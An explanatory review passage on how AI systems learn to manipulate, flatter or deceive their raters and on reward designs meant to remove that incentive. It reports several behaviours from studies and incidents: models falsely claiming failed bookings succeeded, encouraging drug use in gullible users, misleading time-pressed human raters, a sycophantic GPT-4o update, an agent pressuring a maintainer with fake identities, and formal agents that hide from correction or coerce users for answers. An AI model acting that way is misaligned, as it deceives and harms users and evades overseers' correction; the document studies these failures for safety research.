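The difference between these motives matters most when the evaluator loses her influence over the system. An assistant that wants her approval for its own sake still has a reason to seek it, honestly or not, while one that seeks approval only to avoid retraining has no reason to please her once she can no longer retrain it. Milder kinds of manipulation require neither motive. A model that has learned what its graders like can flatter them or make its work look better than it is, as the experiment on Claude Mythos 5 suggests. Threats and elaborate plans to control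 the evaluator require a goal that the system pursues in situations unlike those it trained on.

Researchers may find it harder to tell the motives apart as models get better at recognizing tests. When Højmark and colleagues openly stated a grader's and a user's conflicting preferences in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the user's style. Another model explained that it should side with the user because the graders would reward that.

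## What language models have done to the people who rate them

Most of the graders in those experiments were programs or other AI models. Human graders are slower and more expensive to study, but AI systems have been fooling them since at least 2017.

### The hand in front of the camera

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that fooled its evaluators by placing its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

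The robot could learn to appear to grasp the object without any idea of what its evaluators could see. Agents in this kind of training begin with random movements, and if some happen to look like a grasp, people's choices will reinforce them. The case still counts as deception in its effect, whatever went on inside the agent, because the evaluators formed a false belief and rewarded the robot because of it. The researchers could see what had gone wrong and easily fixed it by adding the white lines, but a person who rates a long answer or a computer program often has no similar aid.

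### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Companies can collect customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from such ratings. They used other language models to play the customers, because repeatedly releasing a harmful chatbot to real customers would have been costly and perhaps unethical.

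The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that can learn from single ratings without comparisons, to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

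| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user more often goes ahead |
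| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model caused few problems outside the advice setting, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The booking setting gives the clearest case of deception, because the model had information that the user lacked and said the opposite.

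In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for the bookings, since no customer can see a hidden error, but many people with a drug problem would presumably value honest advice. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues therefore gave some users backgrounds that suggested gullibility or over-dependence on the chatbot, and gave the rest backgrounds that suggested independence. When only 2% of users were gullible, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

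An invented example shows why so few gullible users can be enough. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from a gullible user and 0 from anyone else, and honest advice earns the reverse. If 2% of users are gullible, a model that treats everyone alike does best with honest advice, which earns 0.98 on average. A model that can tell the groups apart earns 1 by encouraging the gullible users and giving everyone else honest advice. A smaller gullible group comes up less often in training, but the best policy is the same at 2% as at 50%. The experimental result also held when the backgrounds did not describe these users as gullible, so the model apparently needs only some cue that correlates with generous ratings.

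This is the best evidence so far that training on ratings can make a model single out vulnerable people. It also suggests that paid raters are harder to exploit than customers, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

### Why safety training and standard tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

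The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that trained the model against the rejected conversations, and filtering often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the overt harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

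The trained models often scored about the same as the original on published tests of toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them). When only 2% of the therapy users were gullible, the difference in scores disappeared. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data to the training made the tests more misleading, because it improved the scores of models that were still harmful with the users they had learned to exploit. An AI judge could recognize the overt cases when it read conversations like those in training, but it often missed subtler steering, and only the developer has those conversations.

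The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost never led it to reject a harmful answer. The model usually wrote that the answer was good for the user, and quite often that it was willing to deceive the user for that purpose. As with o3, such reasoning is weak evidence about the model's aims.

The study's main limit is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, and nobody knows what share of real customers would give a thumbs-up when encouraged to take drugs. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried to optimize over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not grow significantly. But harmful behaviour also increased in models from Google's Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters, so the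 result isn't limited to one small model.

### Human raters against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people to test whether a model that learned to score well with a reward model would also become better at fooling humans. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a language model against a reward model.

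In the study's first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

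For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies, and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they first observed that students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

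| Training | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

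The outputs had become harder to judge while the raters stayed the same, although Wen and colleagues describe the result as a weakening of people's ability to evaluate. The same people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes on the later outputs. They weren't trying less hard, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. After training, arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often and cited invented statistics that looked more relevant, while wrong programs became harder to read. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

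The raters judged the models only after training, so the models had not been trained on their judgments. The models had learned to exploit a reward model or a stand-in for human testers, and what they learned carried over to people. A detector that was nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a deliberately corrupted model did little better than chance on these models.

### What the raters' mistakes depended on

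A later review of the code weakened the study's main conclusion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward model received no passage. Under these conditions, the reward model could not identify correct answers and the language model could not learn to give them. In the reviewers' own runs, models learned to answer with a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

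Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original set-up had produced no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy.

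They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. They found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut off during training, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had helped demonstrate this with simulated users, so he was not looking for reasons to reject the idea.

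Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the review posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They still regard the deception as unintended, but accept that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

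The raters' mistakes were real, so the study still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training usually has this effect. The corrected experiment suggests that the model answered honestly when it could. This fits the earlier point that deception is the better strategy when honest work brings too little reward, because a model that can't see the passage gains almost nothing by trying to answer correctly.

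*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another experiment in which approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies got the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one set of tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The experiment does not establish that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

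### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has also released a model that pleased its raters too well. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

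OpenAI used users' approval both to train the update and to check it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' approval.

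The episode shows that ratings can push a widely used product towards telling people what they want to hear. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no figures that separate the effects. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Williams's model singled out vulnerable users, but there is no sign that this one did.

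In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon regret, but it would do less about influence they come to welcome, like the conspiracy theories Bob learned to enjoy.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters are to blame for sycophancy in general, as GPT-4o's update might suggest. It studied three small models whose developers had published the versions from each stage of training. The models learned first to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and finally from preferences between replies. The paper measured whether each version gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

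In all nine comparisons, sycophancy after the imitation stage was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage where programs could check the answers. During that stage, the rate at which the model OLMo 3 echoed opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Sycophancy in a finished model is therefore not enough to show that the model learned it from raters.

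These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from fixed sets of comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about a company that keeps adding new customer ratings. Other evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy.

People do have some preference for replies that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to examine three public collections of human choices. People more often preferred the more agreeable reply, but the gap was only 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. Many of these choices were reasonable, since users are often right.

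The collections of ratings differed most when users made false or unjustified claims about morality or their relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way researchers recruit and question raters affects how much flattery the raters reward.

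A small gap can still matter once a model optimizes for it. Ignoring ties, people in the first collection chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. If two replies were otherwise equally good, a model optimized to be chosen would give the more agreeable one every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data passes through the reward model and shifts a trained model's behaviour.

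Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The users were invented and the models did not learn from their reactions, so this was not an attempt to win ratings. But a chatbot with a memory has the kind of information that Williams's model used to pick its targets.

### What flattery does to people

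People seem to rate highly some conversations that serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ways it might weaken users' control over their own lives. Examples included confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and writing personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their control.

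This is a correlation, and people may rate a conversation highly because it dealt with something that mattered to them. But a company that trained on these ratings without correcting for the pattern could reward the conversations Sharma and colleagues worry about.

Experiments can separate the effects of sycophancy from differences between people who seek it and people who don't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict became less willing to repair it than people who received non-sycophantic advice. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophancy therefore affected users' judgement and raised the model's ratings at the same time.

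The participants reported their intentions after using the model, which is not evidence of a lasting change. Wen's study doesn't show one either, because the change was in the material the raters judged, and Williams's users were programs. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible longer process in which agreeable replies encourage someone in a difficult relationship to return and confide more, and the system uses what it learns to steer them. The paper presents this sequence as a mechanism to test, because the studies it cites do not establish all of it. Yang and colleagues mention users who had come to depend on GPT-4o and protested, which suggests lasting attachment. But these users had chosen to keep using the product, so their complaints can't show how much of the attachment the flattery caused.

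None of these experiments or incidents involved an AI system coercing the person who supplied its reward. The blackmail in Jose and Stastny's tests had nothing to do with a rating. Most of the set-ups gave the models little chance to coerce anyone, since the models could only produce text for raters they knew little about and had no leverage over. The *Incident Report* (2026) of AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer, who refused, controlled what code entered the project but did not rate the agent.

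## Designs that give the agent no stake in changing the feedback

In several of those experiments, a model got more reward by manipulating its raters than by doing the task well. Filtering conversations and helping raters judge more accurately both reduce that advantage. Everitt and Hutter look for agents whose objective would give them nothing to gain from changing the feedback, however capable they became. The 2019 version of their paper simplifies the board with the expert and the fool to an example small enough to work out by hand.

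### The expert and the fool

The user wants either rocks or diamonds. The agent can ask an expert, who always tells the truth about which, or a fool, who always answers "rock". The expert has already told it that the user wants diamonds, and it has two actions left. With each, it can fetch a rock, which always works; try to fetch a diamond, which works one time in four; or ask either person. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it fetches what the latest answer named, and 0 otherwise.

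Two attempts at a diamond earn 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If the agent asks the fool instead, it earns nothing for that action, but the latest answer becomes "rock", and it can then fetch a rock for a guaranteed reward of 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward therefore asks the fool, even though it has heard the truth and the user will get no diamonds.

The same comparison works for any number of actions n and any chance p of finding a diamond. Seeking diamonds earns np on average. Asking the fool uses up one action and earns 1 on each of the rest, so it pays when

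n − 1 > np, that is, when n > 1/(1 − p)

With p = 0.25, going to the fool earns more reward if the agent has at least two actions left. With p = 0.9, the two plans tie at ten actions, with 9 each, and going to the fool earns more from the eleventh (10 against 9.9). If it takes k actions to reach the fool, the threshold rises to k/(1 − p), so an agent with p = 0.9 that is 20 steps from the fool has a reason to go only if it has more than 200 actions left. Greater distance and more skill at the honest task raise the threshold, but only p = 1 removes the incentive entirely. This is one reason some researchers favour agents that don't plan far ahead.

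The fool stands for any source of feedback that is easier to satisfy than the user, including the user herself after enough flattery.

### Judging future states by the current reward function

The agent in the example scores a rock it will fetch later by the rule that will be in force then, but it could use the current rule instead. Everitt and Hutter call this current-reward-function optimization and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who ran into the problem while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time k, the agent predicts the states each plan would lead to, scores them all with its present reward function, and takes the first action of the best plan. In symbols, it maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t, rather than the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

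In the example, the current rule is "diamond". A plan that ends with a rock scores 0 under that rule, so asking the fool is now worth 0, while two attempts at a diamond are still worth 0.5.

At the next step the agent does the same with whatever rule is then in force. If the rule has changed, the agent may undo its own work, for example by clearing rocks from the goal area to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents that take such changes of plan into account from agents that ignore them, and the difference matters when people try to correct a mistake.

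Suppose the user wants diamonds, but somebody has recorded "rock" by accident. The agent has ten actions. After the first, the expert will correct the record unless the agent uses that action to hide.

- An agent that plans for later changes expects nine rocks if it hides, worth 9 by the current rule. If it stays, it expects one rock and then nine attempts at diamonds, which the current rule counts as worthless, for a total of 1. It hides.
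- An agent that ignores later changes assumes it will go on fetching rocks whatever the expert says. It scores staying at 10 and hiding at 9, so it stays. The expert corrects the record, and the agent spends its other nine actions looking for diamonds.

The first agent protects its goals from change, as Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote about the drives of advanced AI, predicted in 2008. It protects them from everyone, so on the larger 2019 board, Everitt and Hutter's agent of this kind avoids the expert as well as the fool. The second agent is safer around a user who wants to correct it, but it does nothing to stop a fool who happens to walk past, and it wouldn't take an extra action to hear the expert. The 2019 paper calls this weak corrigibility, where "corrigible" means that people can correct the agent without a struggle. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between the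 two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it.

Research that Everitt and Hutter cite suggests that existing training methods such as Q-learning, which values an action by the best action that could follow it, may naturally ignore changes to the rule. Some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent will actually do next, may naturally plan for them.

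Both kinds of agent need a private reward function, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world but not the function itself. If an agent plans for changes to its reward function, those changes must also provide no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the function just to see how the user reacts.

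These conditions are reasonable for a program on a nearby computer, but a person in the same position breaks the first one. The household robot's owner uses the same standards to rate the robot and to decide whether to wipe up her own crumbs. A robot that judged everything by her present standards could still gain from making her tidier, because the kitchen would then be cleaner by those standards. She also can't rate thousands of imagined kitchens while the robot plans, so in practice the design needs a reward model trained on her ratings, and "current" then refers to today's version of that model. The robot has no reason to influence her in order to change the model, but it may have other reasons to do so.

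### Feedback as evidence about a fixed goal

An agent can also treat the user's goal as a fact that nobody's answer changes. It then pursues whatever the user most probably wants and uses answers only as evidence of what that is. Yudkowsky and Dewey had proposed agents of this general kind, and in 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized the idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. This is a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to infer this from what she does.

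To learn from an answer, the agent needs to know how likely each person would be to give it under each possible goal. In the example, the agent starts by giving rocks and diamonds a probability of 0.5 each. The expert would say "diamond" with probability 1 if the user wanted diamonds and 0 if she wanted rocks, so hearing it raises the probability of diamonds to 1. The fool would say "rock" either way. Had the agent asked him first, Bayes' rule would have given

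P(rocks | fool says "rock") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

which is where it started. The agent learns nothing from him and gains nothing by asking, so the plan to ask the fool and fetch a rock is worth 0. If the agent had not yet heard from the expert, on the other hand, it would have a reason to seek her out, which the agents that stick to their current rule lack.

This works because the designers gave the agent a correct description of the fool. They have to supply it because the agent never observes the true goal and so can't check which answers were right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that people are roughly rational, so that someone chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value to her. If a thumbs-up serves her goal better than a thumbs-down by 2 units, she presses it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. Everitt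 and Hutter point out that this assumption does not cover feedback the agent has tampered with, such as a press made to save the vinyl records.

### Why a learner can't expect to change its mind in a chosen direction

An agent that learns from evidence in this way can't plan to be persuaded. Suppose it believes, wrongly in the fool's case, that both people are right nine times out of ten. After the expert's "diamond" it is 90% sure of diamonds. It then considers asking the fool. It expects him to say "diamond" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which would make it about 98.8% sure, and "rock" with probability 0.18, which would leave it 50% sure. Its average confidence afterwards is

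0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9

exactly what it was before. The general rule is

Σₒ P(o | a) P(θ | o, a) = P(θ)

where θ is a possible goal, a is the question the agent asks and o is the answer. Each term on the left is the probability that the goal is θ and the answer is o, and adding these up over all possible answers leaves the probability that the goal is θ, which the question can't affect. An agent that expected to be surer after asking should be surer already. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

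The agent that asks the fool to earn a reward breaks the rule. It acts as if certain that the goal is diamonds, while knowing that one question will make it act as if certain that the goal is rocks. An agent meant to learn from evidence can also break the rule if its designers hand-code how it interprets answers but let it learn from experience to predict them. For example, a robot that can predict button presses made under threat but must treat them as sincere could plan to become convinced that its owner loves the dirty kitchen. To prevent this, the agent has to use the same model to interpret feedback as it uses to predict it.

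*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns the rule into two definitions. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to learn, averaged over all possible outcomes, doesn't depend on what the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent only discovers those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

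In their example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking is worth 10 to a child who has settled on it, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who has settled on it.

If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will say, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent will say "banker" with probability one half and the choice of parent makes no difference on average. But the process is still influenceable, because if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

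The in-between case can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that is rewarded for winning and will play White or Black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The probability that its reward favours White is one half whether or not it takes this action, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses the reward anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

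A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an option that it knows is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whatever the career turns out to be. A child who knows both parents' answers in advance still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 on offer for medicine, although asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead to one for some reassignment of its rewards. They also prove that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that leads to the same behaviour.

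### Where evidence learning fails

An agent can obey the rule and still be wrong. Suppose the agent that thinks the fool is right nine times out of ten has five actions left and can no longer reach the expert. It expects to earn 5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.125 by going straight for diamonds, and 4 × (0.82 × 0.247 + 0.18 × 0.5), or about 1.17, by asking the fool first, because his answer might be useful. So it asks, hears "rock", and is left 50% sure of each goal. Rocks are four times easier to get, so it fetches four of them, and the user gets nothing she wants. The agent had no incentive to rig its evidence, but it failed because its designers had described the fool incorrectly.

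The opposite mistake makes an agent hard to correct. Suppose the designers' description leads the agent to consider the user so unreliable that each of her answers has the same probability under every goal. She can then tell it a hundred times that it has the wrong goal without changing its beliefs. Ignoring people is sometimes right, since some updates are mistakes, but an agent with a wrong description can't tell which ones. Because it is confident, it also sees no reason to let her change the description.

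Evidence learners also want evidence, and may go to unpleasant lengths for it. Suppose the agent has not heard from anyone yet. Fetching rocks earns 0.5 per action on average. Once it knows the goal, it earns 1 per action if the user wants rocks and 0.25 if she wants diamonds, for an average of 0.625. If it takes k actions to get the truth out of the expert, the effort pays when

0.625(n − k) > 0.5n, that is, when n > 5k

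Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent from choosing which answer it will get, but not from pressuring someone to answer sooner. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user about her preferences. An agent with 100 actions left would spend up to 19 of them getting an answer from an expert who didn't want to talk.

An agent that pursues the user's real goals would leave her alone if its list of possible goals includes her dislike of being interrogated and it already gives that dislike real weight. The agent in the example considers only two possible goals, rocks and diamonds, so it cannot count her distress against questioning her. The design's safety therefore depends on how well the designers anticipated what people might care about before the agent started to learn.

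### The feedback that would have come without the agent

Designers can avoid the hard task of describing how people respond to every kind of pressure by having the agent optimize for the feedback people would have given without its influence. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent that has to maximize the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what that reward is. If it has to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If it has to maximize what the envelope *would have* contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would have been there.

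To build such an agent, the designers choose a safe policy, which the agent need not follow. The agent predicts what would have happened under that policy and what reward function people would have ended up teaching it. Then it uses that reward function to judge what it really does. Formally, the probability of a reward function R in an environment μ is

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π_safe, μ) P(R | h)

where h runs over the complete histories that the safe policy π_safe might produce. The agent's own behaviour does not appear in the formula, so it can't affect the result. This turns any learning process, however riggable, into an uninfluenceable one.

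Suppose the safe policy in the running example is to keep trying for diamonds. Under that policy nobody asks the fool, so the latest answer stays "diamond", and asking the fool and fetching a rock is worth 0. This result depends on the choice of safe policy. If the designer picked one that begins with a visit to the fool, the agent would fetch two rocks and count them as worth 2.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid of 12 squares. An agent can go to a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. It can first ask the father, one square away, or the mother, two squares away. An agent that asks neither averages the two reward functions. The researchers trained an ordinary learner, which accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and a counterfactual learner, whose safe policy is to go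 straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its true return | The counterfactual learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear "banker", then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
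| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unsure which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row seems most relevant to a human evaluator. The ordinary learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it doesn't ask. A robot with the same flaw would avoid its owner whenever it expected her to tell it something inconvenient, and could do so without lying to her or touching the remote. The grid is tiny and the agents know everything about it, so the figures illustrate the definitions rather than predict how a real system would behave.

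Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot is supposed to give wristbands to people aged 18 or over, and it can choose whether to check their ID. Later it works at the bar and earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives everybody a wristband. The designers fix this by rewarding it instead for serving people who *would have* a wristband if it had checked every ID. Checking every ID would annoy the adults, but the designers use that policy only to define who should be drinking. With the new reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

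The agent has to predict the imaginary world correctly. It can learn this from experience if people respond to events in the same way in the real and imaginary worlds, in which case the designers don't need to describe in advance how honest and dishonest feedback arise. The prediction gets harder as the two worlds become more different. For example, if a robot has helped its owner for ten years, nobody can say much about what the owner would think if the robot had spent those years in storage.

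Correcting the agent is a problem here too. Suppose the robot starts vacuuming upstairs and the owner tells it to stop because the baby is asleep. If the robot had followed a safe policy of staying in the cupboard, she would never have given that instruction, so the robot may disregard it. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is no use to people who want actual control over the agent.

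They also propose using random checks. At the concert, staff check the ID of a random 1% of the people the robot has dealt with. The designers can base the reward for drinks only on these people, counting a drink in the robot's favour if the person has valid ID and against it otherwise. Because the robot can't tell beforehand whom staff will check, it does best to treat everyone properly. The reward then depends on real human judgements, as long as the robot can't influence the check itself. This method suits a check on a stranger's date of birth much better than a rating from someone who lives with the robot.

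### Letting people correct the agent

Every design above removes the agent's incentive to ask the fool, but the designs differ in what happens when someone tries to correct an agent's wrong goal. All of these agents assign a value of 0.5 to two attempts at a diamond.

| What the agent optimizes | Value of asking the fool, then fetching a rock | Main assumption | Response to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
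| Observed reward | 1 | None | Resists if the new rule would pay less |
| Current rule, planning for changes | 0 | The rule affects the world only through the agent | Resists |
| Current rule, ignoring changes | 0 | The same | Neither resists nor seeks it |
| The goal that feedback is evidence of | 0 | A correct account of how feedback arises | Welcomes what it believes and ignores the rest |
| The rule people would have taught under a safe policy | 0 | A well-chosen policy and accurate predictions | Ignores corrections that would not have happened under that policy |

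Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how compensation can make even an ordinary reward maximizer accept correction. In the example of the agent with ten actions and a record that wrongly reads "rock", the agent earns 9 if it hides from the expert. If it stays, it earns 1 for the first rock and then 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 for diamonds, or 3.25 in total, so it hides. To change this, the designers give it extra reward at the moment of correction, equal to the difference between what it could have expected under the old rule and what it can expect under the new one, which is 9 − 2.25 = 6.75. Staying is then worth 10, so the agent stays. The compensation also stops the agent from preparing early for the new rule, since any extra it could earn from diamonds would reduce the compensation by the same amount. But the scheme is fragile because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, the agent would neither gain nor lose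 by deleting it, and so has no incentive to keep it in place.

Everitt and Hutter prefer to combine designs. An agent could learn about the user's goal from evidence, so that it can prepare for several possible goals, while ignoring the possibility that someone might replace the learning procedure. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a procedure that keeps the current rule, and the agent would have no reason to prevent this. In 2019 they also suggested running three of the designs side by side and letting them vote on or veto one another's plans. This should help if the designs fail for different reasons, but less if all three rely on the same mistaken predictions about people.

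Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about combining learning with correction, writing that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". The designers of an uninfluenceable agent therefore have to specify a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Much of the appeal of human feedback is that designers don't have to do this.

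### Rewards based on the agent's history or beliefs

None of these designs protects what the evaluator sees. If a camera checks for diamonds, the agent can spend one action taping a picture of a diamond over the lens and then receive a reward of 1 on every later action. The fool offered the same trade, so taping the lens is worthwhile under the same condition, n > 1/(1 − p). Judging future states by the current rule doesn't help, because the agent is rewarded under that rule whenever the camera shows a diamond, and the picture makes it show one.

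One design bases the reward on the full history of observations and actions, R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ), instead of only the latest observation. Such a rule can withhold the reward because the agent taped something to the lens five steps earlier. Everitt and Hutter show that a suitable rule of this kind exists whenever some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, since the rule can reward the agent only while it behaves in exactly that way. On one of their boards, that means moving one step up, then one step right, and then stopping.

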